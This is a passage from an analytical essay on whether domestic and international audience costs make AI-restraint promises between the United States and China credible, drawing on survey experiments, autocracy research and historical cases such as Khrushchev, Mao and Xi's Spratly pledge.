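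None of these leaders suffered a loss that anyone can trace to a broken AI promise. They may have paid a small penalty, however, because ordinary polls could not have detected one. Suppose a breach lowered a party's support from 25 per cent to 24.5. Pollsters usually interview one or two thousand people, but each poll would need about 58,000 for a half-point drop between two polls to stand out from sampling error. Even then, nobody could tell whether the broken promise or something else that month had caused the drop.

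There are also very few cases. If a visible penalty followed 60 per cent of all broken AI promises, three cases in a row without one would still occur about 6 per cent of the time. The cases are not random either, since leaders avoid promises that they would be punished for breaking. The British manifesto set no date, and Trump never made a pledge that his later policy would have broken.

More importantly, none of the three cases involved a clear promise of restraint to a rival. If the United States promised China not to build a particular weapon and then built it, the breach would be easier to describe than a bill that never appeared, and more people would think it mattered, though some of them would approve. The British and European cases provide little evidence of whether approval or disapproval would be stronger.

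The two cases are better evidence of how leaders retreat. Neither leader openly renounced the promise. British ministers postponed the bill, widened its scope, consulted, pointed to other laws and finally argued for an international agreement instead. Opponents could not point to a single day on which the government had broken its word. If voters wait for such a day before punishing a leader, they may never do so.

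Burnham's plans for the G20 should be a slightly better test, because he has named the forum, the document and the year. But the G20 works by consensus, so any other member can block the Manchester Compact. If there is no agreement by the end of 2027, Burnham can blame the US or China, and he may well be right.

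## Audience costs in China and other autocracies

An AI agreement between the United States and China depends on two leaders, and Xi Jinping does not face voters who could remove him for hiding an AI accident or automating part of China's nuclear command. Audience costs can make his promises believable only if some other group in China is able and willing to punish him for breaking them, and the US government knows it.

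### The supposed advantage of democracies

Fearon's model suggested that democracies could signal their intentions more credibly than autocracies, and many scholars came to treat this as established. Their evidence came mostly from large datasets of international disputes, in which countries seemed less likely to resist a democracy.

Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, re-examined this evidence and found it weak. The most commonly used data sets contain few threats of any kind, and few successful ones by democracies. Many of the disputes are incidents such as the seizure of a fishing boat, in which nobody demanded anything. Researchers had also counted a threat as effective if the other country did not respond with force, although a country can refuse a demand without fighting. Downes and Sechser then used a data set of explicit demands backed by threats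 of force, and found that democracies succeeded no more often than other states.

This comparison has a selection problem too, because democratic leaders may make threats in different kinds of cases than autocrats do. But it leaves little historical support for the idea that an American promise deserves more trust than a Chinese one simply because Americans elect their leaders.

Elections may matter less for audience costs than the media and opposition parties that Potter and Baum emphasise. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's estimates in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* suggest that a free press, the rules for appointing and removing leaders, and historical rivalries affect audience costs beyond the effect of regime type. China has historical rivals but no free press, and its rules for removing a leader are hard to use against one as powerful as Xi.

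### How officials can punish an autocrat

In *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), the political scientist Jessica Weeks argued that scholars had underestimated how vulnerable many autocrats are. Few need to worry about voters, but most depend on senior officials, generals or relatives who could remove them. Weeks set out three conditions for such a group to impose an audience cost.

The officials must be able to act together. Each may want the leader gone but fear being the only one to say so, since a failed plotter can expect prison or worse. If the leader personally controls the secret police, even sounding out a colleague is dangerous. Officials also have less reason to act if they owe their jobs to him and would probably fall with him.

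The Soviet Union after Stalin met this condition. The men who planned Nikita Khrushchev's removal in 1964 first secured the support of the KGB, the security service, and of majorities in the party's leading bodies. Khrushchev had no police force of his own to warn him. Nearly all top officials kept their posts afterwards, so they had risked little by abandoning him. In North Korea, by contrast, Kim Il Sung once purged 17 of the 26 members of his Politburo and put relatives in powerful positions.

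The officials must also think that backing down from a threat is worse for a leader than conceding at the start. Weeks saw no clear reason why officials would value credibility or competence less than voters do. Officials are also harder to deceive than voters, because a leader cannot easily hide a retreat from the people who run the government with him.

Finally, foreign governments must be able to see that the leader could lose his job. Weeks thought this condition was not hard to meet in a stable regime. After the Cuban missile crisis, for example, Western newspapers reported that Khrushchev faced criticism at home for withdrawing the missiles.

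Weeks tested the argument on disputes between 1946 and 1999. She estimated how often a country responded with military action when a challenger threatened or used force against it, accounting for factors such as military strength and distance. A lower rate suggests that the challenger was more credible.

| Type of government making the challenge | Estimated chance of a military response |
|---|---|
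| Stable democracy | 27% |
| Single-party regime | 27% |
| Monarchy run by a ruling family | 27% |
| Military regime | 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime, in which the leader controls appointments and the security services | 48% |

In Weeks's data, democracies make more effective threats than autocracies as a whole only because the autocracies include personalist regimes and unstable governments. However, Downes and Sechser later criticised this kind of data, so her figures are not good evidence that single-party regimes make effective threats. Her argument about officials does not depend on those figures, and a rival could reasonably use it to decide what to look for in China.

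#### Where Xi's China falls

China looked much more like Weeks's single-party type under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, who shared power with other party leaders and stepped down after two terms. Susan Shirk, a specialist on Chinese politics, argued in *The Return to Personalistic Rule* (2018) that Xi was reversing this arrangement. That year China abolished the presidency's two-term limit. In 2022 Xi began a third term as party leader and filled the party's top committee with allies. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces.

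Barbara Geddes, whose classification Weeks used, identified personalist regimes partly by whether the leader personally controls the security services and whether access to high office depends on his favour. Both now seem closer to true than false of Xi. Yet the Communist Party still has working organisations throughout the country, and most of its officials could expect to continue their careers under another leader. China is probably best described as a single-party state that has become much more personalist.

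In *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022), Joseph Torigian studied the power struggles that followed the deaths of Stalin and Mao and concluded that personal prestige, compromising information and control of the security forces mattered more than party rules. If so, even a party that removes its leader may not be punishing him for any particular decision. Khrushchev's colleagues resented his farm policies and constant reorganisations as well as his handling of Cuba, so his fall provides little evidence about whether leaders are punished for backing down.

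Foreign experts also disagree about whether Xi's purges show that he is secure or that he fears his colleagues. An American official who cannot tell which is true has no good estimate of the penalty Xi would face for breaking an AI promise.

Xi has one advantage over an American president in making credible pledges because he stays in office. He and Biden made their statement on human control of nuclear weapons in November 2024, and two years later only Xi was still in a position to keep it or break it. If China broke it, he could not blame a predecessor. But his staying in office adds less credibility than it otherwise would, because no one in China can hold him responsible.

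### Protest as a signal

Even without elections, an autocrat may be able to show foreigners that he is under public pressure. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that the government's decision to permit or stop an anti-foreign protest is informative because protests are risky. A crowd denouncing Japan can turn on its own government, especially if the government then gives way to Japan. Permitting the protest therefore makes it riskier for a leader to back down.

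Stopping a protest can instead signal reassurance, in Weiss's account, because the government accepts some resentment at home to keep a compromise possible. In May 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the Chinese authorities let students demonstrate outside the US embassy in Beijing. In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane, they kept students off the streets, and China released the American crew after 11 days.

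Chubb (2026) argues in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling* that public anger can serve as a signal in a crisis even without street protests. During the 2012 dispute with the Philippines over Scarborough Shoal, a wave of nationalism on the Chinese internet drew foreign attention to Beijing's threats, while the state's visible management of it suggested that China would hold back if the Philippines did. *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, a survey of experts in the region, found that such displays of nationalism made respondents think China more likely to use force, but generally moved their policy preferences against Beijing.

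Protests seem unlikely to support an AI pledge, because permitting a protest makes a tough stance more credible, and nobody in China is marching for AI restraint. Suppression could in principle reassure Washington, for example if censors removed posts by nationalist bloggers demanding that China give AI control of its missiles. But Chinese censors delete posts every day at little political risk, so deleting these would send a much weaker signal than clearing an angry crowd away from a foreign embassy.

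### What Chinese and Russian citizens punish

Several researchers have run experiments like the US ones in autocracies. In the most detailed, *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime* (2021), Li and Chen surveyed 5,375 Chinese adults online in three waves in 2014 and 2015. Their 2018 draft gives the full results.

In the first two waves, respondents read Tomz's story about one country invading another, with China in place of the United States. In the third, they read about the United Nations sending peacekeepers to a war zone. China either stayed out, promised troops and sent them, promised troops and sent none, or sent troops and withdrew them midway. The table shows how many percentage points higher disapproval was when the government went back on its word than when it stayed out from the start. The American figures are from Tomz's original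 study.

| What the government did before backing out | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened force | 12 | 16 |
| Displayed force | 7.5 | 16 |
| Used force without casualties | 6.8 | 23 |
| Used force and suffered casualties | 13 | 32 |
| Promised peacekeepers | 7.3 | Not tested |
| Sent peacekeepers | 10 | Not tested |

Chinese citizens evidently mind when their government breaks its word, and for similar reasons to Americans. Of those who disapproved in the peacekeeping experiment and gave a clear answer, 62 per cent mentioned damage to China's reputation or credibility. Unlike in the United States, however, the penalty did not grow steadily as the government escalated. Li and Chen suggest that the Chinese public gave the government credit for showing strength, which partly made up for the retreat.

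The peacekeeping result is the most relevant to AI because it concerns a promise to cooperate. It also compares a broken promise with silence, which Levy and colleagues' American experiment did not. A government that promises to report AI accidents and then does not resembles one that promises peacekeepers and sends none, so a penalty of around 7 points is plausible if everyone hears of the failure.

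A promise of restraint is different because China would break it by building something, such as an AI weapon it had renounced. None of the Chinese experiments tested a government that had promised to hold back and then acted. But respondents seemed to give credit for showing strength, which suggests that the public would penalize the government less for breaking such a promise, and might even reward it.

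The respondents were younger, better educated and more urban than the country as a whole, and some may have been careful about what they told a survey company. But they were willing to criticise the government, since 41 per cent disapproved of its conduct in the first two waves. A more serious problem is that the surveys took place before Xi removed the presidential term limit, and people may be more guarded now.

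#### Explicit threats and bluster

*Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two experiments on China's territorial and maritime disputes, one with an invented crisis and one that reminded people of real events. Citizens disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened force. But they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government didn't act on. The government could win further approval for restraint by presenting it as a path to later success.

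A Chinese leader can therefore choose, through his wording, whether to risk a penalty. This makes an explicit promise more informative than a vague one, but Xi's statements on AI have been closer to vague promises.

In a 2015 survey experiment reported in *Can China Back Down?* (2017), Quek and Johnston found that a Chinese leader retreating from a confrontation with Japan could reduce public pressure by threatening economic sanctions instead of force, appealing to China's identity as a peaceful nation, pointing to the economic cost of war, or accepting UN mediation. But an American military threat could make the public more hostile and a retreat harder. If this carries over to AI pledges, an American threat after China broke one might lead the Chinese public to defend the breach.

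Chinese public opinion is less warlike than its reputation, even on territorial disputes. In a survey reported in The Diplomat's *A Glimpse Into Chinese Nationalism* (2014), 41 per cent accepted sending troops as an option in the dispute with Japan over the Senkaku/Diaoyu islands, while more than 57 per cent accepted a negotiated compromise. The government's behaviour also suggests that it has room to de-escalate. Tønnesson's *When and How China De-escalates in Crises* (2023) reviews three decades of crises and argues that China tends to back down, amid heavy rhetoric, when it risks a major conflict.

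#### Punishment from people who already oppose the leader

In *Microfoundations of domestic audience costs in nondemocratic regimes* (2025), Michal Smetana tested reactions to empty threats in Russia, which is closer than China to the personalist type. Russians in the study also disapproved of a leader who threatened force and backed down, but the effect was significantly stronger among opponents of the regime.

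This makes the average penalty a poor guide to how much support Vladimir Putin would lose. He cannot lose the support of people who already oppose him, and many of his most active opponents are in prison or abroad. The loyal officials and citizens whose support he needs were less troubled by an empty threat.

Li and Chen found a similar pattern in China. Backing down raised disapproval by 11 points among people outside the Communist Party but by only 6.3 points among its members. This fits poorly with Weeks's theory, which relies on people inside the regime. But the survey included so few party members that a 5-point gap could easily be due to chance. Ordinary members also don't represent the elite well, since the party has about 100 million members and, by an estimate Li and Chen cite, fewer than 500 people help choose its leaders.

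#### From disapproval to pressure

When Li and Chen asked people what they would do if they disliked the government's foreign policy, 40 per cent said they would do nothing, often because they thought an ordinary person's opinion did not count. Another 17 per cent would complain on social media, 11 per cent would complain to the government and 2 per cent would protest. Among those who had disapproved of the government in the experiment, 4 per cent mentioned protest.

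China has more than a billion adults, so if a broken promise turned 7.3 per cent of them against the government and 4 per cent of those protested, about 3 million people would take part. This estimate is very rough, because more people say in surveys that they would protest than actually do, and the Chinese phrase that Li and Chen translate as "protest" can also mean lodging an objection. But it helps explain why the party watches online opinion so closely. A leader who fears unrest might respond to a few percentage points of disapproval that an American president would ignore.

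Xi can also respond to public disapproval by hiding its cause. In September 2025, microphones at a parade in Beijing caught Xi and Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Chinese officials quickly suppressed discussion of the conversation at home while the clip spread abroad. They would have at least as much reason to suppress a report that China had broken an AI agreement, and far fewer people would have seen the evidence live.

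### No public demand for AI restraint

Chinese citizens may feel strongly about islands they learned about at school, but there is little sign that they want their government to hold back on AI. In an Edelman poll described in *Trust in AI far higher in China than West, poll shows* (2025), 87 per cent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent in the United States. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) cites a KPMG survey in which 69 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans.

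Yaqiu Wang, a human rights researcher, warns against taking this enthusiasm for AI at face value. The government has censored articles that questioned whether China was becoming an isolated "AI island" or warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work. When the law professor Lao Dongyan criticised state surveillance, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. People who read little criticism of AI will express fewer doubts about it, and those who do have doubts may keep them private.

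Audience costs depend more on organisations that can put pressure on leaders than on poll numbers. Americans who dislike what their government does with AI can turn to journalists, courts, campaign groups, trade unions and local officials. Wang argues that China has no independent sources of pressure like these, because since 2012 the state has crushed the groups that could have turned private worries into public demands. Chinese technology executives also avoid disagreeing with the state in public, having seen Jack Ma disappear from public view after he criticised financial regulators. So even if many Chinese people privately wanted Xi to keep an AI promise, they would have trouble finding one another.

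Wang expects Washington to enter AI negotiations under pressure from public debate while Beijing presents a unified position. Beijing's unified position probably makes it easier for Xi to sign an agreement and keep to it, since no opposition party can call it a gift to America, but it also makes it easier for him to abandon one.

#### Suspicion of the United States

The Chinese public could punish Xi for restraint if they saw it as giving in to American pressure. The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* reports a survey of 2,506 adults between October 2025 and January 2026, in which 73 per cent saw the United States as a threat to China's security. Asked about American limits on sales of AI chips and other semiconductors to China, 40 per cent preferred to restrict exports of rare earths, 35 per cent to invest in China's own chip industry, and only 4 per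 cent to negotiate.

While these controls remain, a promise to limit Chinese AI would be easy to portray as surrender, and breaking it as standing up to Washington. However, 57 per cent of the same respondents expected the trade conflict to end in a balanced agreement with low tariffs on both sides. The public seems open to a deal between equals, so Xi could probably defend AI limits that visibly bound the United States too.

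Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, surveyed people in China and the United States and found that each public trusted its own government most on AI and the rival government least. If Washington accused Beijing of a secret breach, most Chinese people who heard the accusation would therefore be inclined to believe Beijing's denial. People who saw AI as beneficial and favoured international cooperation trusted everyone more, including the rival, but they would still need some evidence to believe the accusation.

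#### What Xi has said about human control

For years, Xi has spoken publicly about controlling AI. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which he launched in October 2023, calls for AI to remain under human control. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the party's leading officials, that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable".

Xi has said this to his own officials as well as to foreigners, which helps because a general who wanted to automate a missile unit would have to explain how his plan was consistent with Xi's instructions. These statements restrain his subordinates, but Xi can revise his position whenever he likes. The statements also don't specify who should be in control. Wang points out that for Beijing, AI safety includes ideological control and the security of the regime, so officials could call a system controllable because it reliably obeys the party, even if no person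 approves each of its actions.

### Other possible sources of a penalty

#### Party elites

Senior officials would be a better audience for an AI pledge than voters in one important respect, because they would be much more likely to know if the leader broke it. An American voter might have a 5 per cent chance of learning that the armed forces had secretly automated a command system, whereas the members of China's Central Military Commission would almost certainly know because they would have approved it.

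The Chinese officials who would know about a breach are unlikely to punish Xi for it. Those who helped to plan it would share the blame, and most would probably have supported it as necessary for China's defence. If, for illustration, they were certain to know but had only a 1 per cent chance of acting against him, a penalty would be less likely than in a country where voters had a 5 per cent chance of finding out and punished the leader half the time, which gives a 2.5 per cent chance overall. Losing power would be much worse for Xi than losing a few points of approval is for a president, but his colleagues have little reason to remove him for deceiving the United States.

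Punishment by elites is more plausible if breaking the pledge leads to disaster. If a concealed AI accident led to a military confrontation or damaging sanctions, rivals could use it as evidence of Xi's incompetence. But they would be punishing him for the disaster, and would probably do so even if he had promised nothing.

#### The leader's prestige

China presents itself as a responsible power on AI. China Daily, a state newspaper, calls AI a global public good and contrasts China's emphasis on coordination with American policy. Xi personally launched China's main proposals, so he would be embarrassed if China were caught breaking its commitments, particularly in the developing countries he hopes will support the proposals.

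Xi's record on an earlier promise of restraint suggests that this embarrassment may not matter much at home. At a public appearance with President Obama at the White House in September 2015, he said that China "does not intend to pursue militarization" of the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. China later installed missiles on artificial islands there. American officials have cited the broken promise ever since, while Beijing calls the installations defensive and accuses the United States of militarising the region. There is no sign that Xi lost support in China, where most people regard the islands as Chinese and would have welcomed their defence.

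On the same visit, Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through hacking. The American security firm FireEye found fewer intrusions by China-based groups after the agreement, although the decline had begun a year earlier. American officials later accused China of violating the agreement. To the extent that the agreement worked, the most likely reason is that Washington had been preparing sanctions, and the Chinese public had no obvious part in it.

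In both cases, a state that breaks its word loses credibility with other countries. That loss may be considerable, and it can restrain an autocrat as well as a democrat, but it does not depend on an audience in China.

#### Rules already in force

China regulates some uses of AI more strictly than the United States does. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules since August 2023. Wang notes that Beijing can move quickly against products such as chatbots designed to make users emotionally dependent. Arguably, a government with such rules would find it hard to go back on a promise about AI safety.

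The public does seem able to influence policy on jobs. Lawfare's *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (2026) describes a 2025 ruling in which a court sided with a worker whose employer had replaced him with an automated system. The government wants 70 per cent of key sectors to adopt AI by 2027, but it also fears collective action by large numbers of unemployed people. If Xi had promised other countries that China would protect workers from automation, breaking the promise might well cause trouble at home, but most of the anger would be about lost jobs rather than the broken promise.

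Domestic rules mostly make a pledge credible by showing that the leader gains little from breaking it, rather than by adding a penalty. A government that already tests public chatbots for its own reasons needs no penalty to keep testing them. An American negotiator could therefore reasonably trust China to go on regulating chatbots. But the rules on public services do not cover military systems or secret research, so they are poor evidence of what China will do in those areas. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, also observes that the international framework China promotes gives little attention to non-governmental actors, who might otherwise help to expose a breach.

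Xi's self-interest may be the best reason to believe him about nuclear weapons. A leader who has purged so many generals presumably wants to decide on any launch himself rather than leave it to an officer or a machine. The Soviet Union faced a similar choice in the 1980s, when it built Perimeter, a system to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but kept a small crew of officers in a bunker to make the final decision. The system entered service in 1985, and the Western public learned of it only in 1993.

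Soviet leaders thus kept humans in control without any pressure from citizens, who did not know that the system existed. Xi may have similar reasons to leave the final decision to a human. He could still automate the warnings and recommendations he receives before deciding, and Chinese citizens would be no more likely to find out than Soviet citizens were.

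## Whether rival governments notice and believe the penalty

A penalty at home makes an American president's AI promise more believable in Beijing only if Chinese officials expect that penalty. According to Snyder and Borghard, those officials would have to look for information about the president's audience at home, estimate how likely it was to punish her, and judge whether she felt vulnerable. They would also have to believe that voters would punish her for breaking her word, and not just for adopting a policy they disliked.

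A rival can do harm by underestimating or overestimating the penalty. In the earlier example of a clear pledge, a leader who would gain 2 from a breach kept her word because she expected a penalty of 4. If the rival thinks the penalty is only 1, it will expect her to break the pledge and give her nothing for making it. She then does better to stay silent and do as she likes, and both sides lose the benefit of a promise she would have kept. If the penalty is really 1 but the rival thinks it is 4, the rival will trust the pledge, and she gets 4 by making and breaking it, compared with 3 by keeping it.

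### What people expect of a foreign public

Takei and colleagues tested whether people in a threatened country expect the other side's leader to lose public approval at home for backing down. In October 2025 they asked 1,404 American adults to imagine a dispute in 2035 between the United States and "Country A" over an American military base in a neighbouring country. In one version, Country A's leader threatened to remove the base by force if the Americans stayed. In the other, the leader made no threat. The United States then said it would keep the base, and Country A did nothing. Respondents were asked whether they thought the people of Country A approved of their leader's handling of the situation.

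The share who expected approval was 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat. The drop was similar whether respondents had read that Country A had an elected government (27.1 points) or a dictator (30.0 points), and the difference could easily be due to chance. Before respondents learned that no attack had come, the threat had raised the share who thought one likely by 21.8 points for the democracy and 23.7 for the dictatorship.

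This is mildly encouraging for an agreement with Xi, since Americans apparently do not assume that a dictator can back down without a penalty. But a dictator can survive a great deal of public disapproval, and respondents judged only what the people of Country A would think, not what the officials who might remove him would think.

The expected penalties also look too large. When Tomz asked Americans about their own president's empty threat, the penalty was 16 points, and Li and Chen found 12 points in China. The stories and questions differed, so the comparison is rough. If people do overestimate how harshly foreigners punish their leaders, an insincere leader could exploit that, as in the example above.

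It is also unclear whether respondents believed the threat because of the expected penalty. Takei and colleagues acknowledge that public threats may work in other ways, for instance by putting a country's reputation abroad at risk. In one of Quek's 2017 experiments, 54 per cent of respondents found a threat credible even after reading that the country had paid nothing to make it.

#### Officials and promises

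Takei and colleagues surveyed the public partly because researchers can rarely recruit enough officials to detect a small effect. They point to earlier work on resolve in which results from the American public largely held for members of the Israeli parliament. They also cite the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo's less reassuring finding that experienced leaders rely more on their existing beliefs and intuitions than on an adversary's signals. Survey respondents also had an easier task than a real official, because the researchers asked them directly about the foreign public, while an official reading an intelligence report has to think of the question herself.

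Threats may be a poor guide to promises here too. Some of the 28.6 points presumably reflect an expected belligerence cost, which would not apply to a promise of restraint. People may also expect a foreign public to forgive a breach that makes its country stronger. An American who read that China had automated its missile launches after promising never to do so might well expect Chinese citizens to approve.

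Researchers could test this by asking Chinese respondents whether American voters would turn against a president who broke an AI promise to China. If most said no, the threat of punishment by voters would add little to the promise's credibility, even if they would in fact punish her.

### What Khrushchev and Mao noticed

Nikita Khrushchev had unusually good information about President Kennedy's political problems but made little use of it. At their 1961 meeting in Vienna, Kennedy asked him not to demand concessions that would weaken him at home, where he had won a very narrow election and faced hawkish opponents in Congress. According to Snyder and Borghard, Khrushchev told him not to worry about withdrawing from Berlin, because American prestige would not be involved and "everybody will understand this". Before the Soviet Union sent missiles to Cuba, its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko,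 warned that they would cause a "political explosion" in the United States. Khrushchev went ahead without consulting any specialists on the United States.

Audience cost theory requires a rival to believe that a public threat makes it harder for a leader to retreat, but there is little sign that Khrushchev thought this about Kennedy. When Khrushchev publicly proposed trading the missiles in Cuba for American missiles in Turkey, an aide later said, it occurred to nobody around him that the publicity would make the trade more difficult for the White House. He did think about American politics in other ways. He seems to have expected Kennedy to keep quiet about the missiles in Cuba until after the congressional elections in November 1962, when they would be too dangerous to attack, and he saw Kennedy as a captive of the "reactionaries" around him.

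Preparations for war seem to have impressed Khrushchev more. Quek describes three pieces of intelligence that reached him just before he wrote to Kennedy on 26 October proposing a settlement. The Pentagon had put American forces on their second-highest level of alert, an American journalist had let slip to Soviet agents that an invasion of Cuba was close, and American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Khrushchev could understand these signs without a theory about American voters. A Chinese official who wants to know whether a president will keep an AI promise may similarly learn more from what American laboratories and the Pentagon are building than from the president's approval rating.

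Mao Zedong may have misread Indian politics even more badly. In September 1959 Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru published his government's uncompromising letters to China about the disputed border, and some historians think the resulting public anger left him unable to compromise. Snyder and Borghard doubt this, because Nehru and the Indian public both wanted a hard line anyway. But research based on the records of a Politburo meeting that year suggests Mao would not have seen the constraint even if it had existed. He took criticism of China in the Indian press as evidence that the Indian government supported rebels in Tibet. According to one Chinese military historian, Mao also believed Nehru was being belligerent partly to distract Indians from problems at home.

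Snyder and Borghard offer a psychological explanation. People tend to see a rival country as more united than it is, and to attribute its actions to its own inclinations when it is responding to pressure. An official who thinks this way about an AI promise will consider what sort of government made it, but may overlook what would happen to a leader who broke it.

Rivals can still follow public opinion closely. Haitians who resisted American intervention under President Clinton gathered on a dock and shouted "Mogadishu!", a reminder that he had abandoned a mission in Somalia after light casualties. They were right that Americans had little enthusiasm for the operation, which only 31 per cent supported when it went ahead in 1994. But they were judging whether Americans wanted to fight rather than whether Americans would punish Clinton for an empty threat. A Chinese official could similarly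 study polls on AI and learn that Americans want both safety rules and the lead over China. That would be useful to know, but it would be equally true if the president had made no pledge.

#### How far to trust the historical record

The historian Marc Trachtenberg studied a dozen crises between great powers and, in a passage that Quek quotes, found "little evidence" that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them. According to Slantchev (2012), Trachtenberg also claimed that opponents ignore democratic leaders even when those leaders do commit themselves. Slantchev replied in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences* that Trachtenberg had overlooked how the theory had developed since 1994 and that the evidence from many of his cases was unpersuasive.

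Historical records could easily understate how often rivals notice audience costs, because leaders do not write down every reason for a decision, and disputes in which the rival clearly sees the penalty may never become crises. These gaps do not explain Khrushchev's case as easily, since two people told him about Kennedy's position at home and he discounted both warnings. His case does not prove that rivals usually fail to notice, but it shows that a leader with every reason to pay attention may not.

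### When the other side does not do the sums

Misreadings also occur in laboratory games, where the rules are far simpler than in a crisis. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) reports three experiments in which one player could pay a sunk cost to show determination in a dispute. Players randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to pay, as the theory predicts. But paying did not affect their opponents as these players expected. Opponents were about as likely to give way to a threat without the payment as to one with it.

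The payment was small, at 2 on a scale of 10, but Quek had chosen the payoffs so that, in theory, only a determined player would find it worth making. The opponents could have worked this out and been convinced, but apparently most did not.

Takei and colleagues contrast this result with their own, in which people did recognise the penalty for an empty threat. The difference may lie in how much reasoning each task involved. Anyone who follows politics can guess that the public will be annoyed with a leader who backs down, but it is harder to infer a leader's intentions from the size of the penalty they are willing to risk. If that is right, a Chinese official might agree that Americans would disapprove of a broken AI promise and still not treat the promise as evidence that the president means it.

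### A reputation abroad

A rival government doesn't need to predict how foreign voters would react to a broken pledge if it intends to punish the breach itself. When a state breaks its word, other countries may stop believing its future commitments, a loss known as an international reputation cost. Chinese officials may be unsure how Americans would react if their government broke an AI promise, but they have a much better idea of whether they themselves would sign another agreement afterwards.

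A rival may also discover breaches that voters never hear about. Let *q* be the chance that it does, and *r* what the leader loses if it stops believing her country. She now keeps her word if *p·a* + *q·r* is at least *g*. Suppose voters have a 5 per cent chance of learning of a secret breach and would impose a penalty of 8, so the expected penalty is only 0.4. If the rival's intelligence agencies have a 40 per cent chance of finding out and she would lose 5 if they did, that adds 2. The total of 2.4 is enough to stop a leader who would gain 2 from a breach, but not one who would gain 10. The leader has to guess how good the rival's spies are, which the rival roughly knows, so she may wrongly think she will get away with a breach.

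#### A record of restraint

In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro tested whether a country's past conduct affects belief in its promises. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to advise on an imaginary crisis in 2025. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku/Diaoyu islands, which Japan administers. It threatened to harass American forces in the region if the United States refused, and said it looked forward to peaceful relations.

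In every version of the scenario, China had made a deal with Vietnam in 2020 to divide another group of islands. The researchers varied whether China had respected that deal ever since or tried to renegotiate it under pressure, and whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region. The table shows how much each fact changed the average answers. Respondents rated China's promise and its threat on five-point scales, and their own willingness to resist on a four-point scale.

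| What respondents read | Belief that China would leave US forces alone if it got the islands | Belief that China would carry out its threat | Willingness to resist the demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| China was stronger, not the United States | −0.18 | +0.40 | −0.18 |
| China had respected its deal with Vietnam | +0.34 | No difference | −0.29 |

Superior power made China's threat more believable and its promise less so. This is a problem for any country that hopes to reassure its rivals while gaining a lead in AI. But a record of restraint raised belief in the promise by almost twice as much as superior power lowered it, and it did not make the threat look weaker. There was no sign that such a record helped a strong China less than a weak one.

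Cebul and colleagues argue that a record of restraint suggests that a state has limited aims and gives it something to lose by cheating. They cite Otto von Bismarck, who took no territory from Austria after defeating it and then tied Germany into a series of treaties, which calmed its neighbours' fears for a time. By contrast, after American troops crossed into North Korea in October 1950, Mao dismissed Washington's promises of restraint and concluded that war with the United States was inevitable.

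The United States and China have hardly any record of keeping AI promises to each other, because the promises are new. They could build a record by reporting minor incidents through the channel they announced in September, though that would be weak evidence of how either would handle a serious incident.

#### Separating the broken promise from the aggression

In Cebul and colleagues' scenario, the China that broke its word to Vietnam had also bullied Vietnam, so respondents could have distrusted it for the bullying alone. A later experiment avoided this problem by keeping the conduct the same and changing only whether it broke a promise. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan would announce a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Some also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint.

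Americans who read about China's earlier, broken commitment believed its future commitments less than those who did not, by 0.40 points on a four-point scale. The share who said they would be likely to believe China was 18 percentage points lower. For Japan, belief was only 0.16 points lower, and the five-percentage-point difference in the share of believers could have been due to chance. Americans may have attributed China's breach to bad intentions and Japan's to circumstances, or they may simply have welcomed a stronger Japan as an ally.

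If other nations judge the same way, an American president who broke an AI promise to China would lose credibility mostly in China. Japan and Britain, whose cooperation the United States needs more, might see the breach as understandable or even useful to them. If China broke such a promise, however, the countries most likely to hold it against China would include the United States, which controls China's access to advanced AI chips.

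Losing credibility had little effect on anything else respondents reported. Those who read about the earlier commitment were not clearly less willing to work with either government. Eight comparisons covered support for the new policy, willingness to cooperate, and trust in each country's government and citizens, and only three showed a significant fall. There was no sign that China lost more than Japan on these measures.

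Washington has treated Xi in much this way. American officials still complain that he broke his 2015 promise about the Spratly Islands, yet both Biden and Trump later reached understandings with him about AI. They probably had little choice, because no other country could offer what China could. A state that others need to deal with can break a promise and still find partners for the next one, although they may ask for more proof. A state with a decisive lead in AI might care even less about breaking a promise.

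#### Who pays, and when

Reputation costs may also fall on someone other than the leader who broke the promise. In 2003 Muammar Gaddafi agreed to dismantle Libya's nuclear programme after repeatedly seeking assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him. In 2011 the United States and its allies intervened militarily against his government, which Cebul and colleagues say arguably broke those assurances. Within days, North Korea's foreign ministry said the disarmament deal had been a trick to leave Libya defenceless. American negotiators have faced that argument ever since, including under presidents who had no part in the decision to intervene.

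A leader who cares about her country's standing will take such losses into account, but one who cares mainly about her own career may ignore any that come after she leaves office. Xi may still be in power when they come, so he has more reason to worry about them than a second-term American president.

### How Washington and Beijing judge each other

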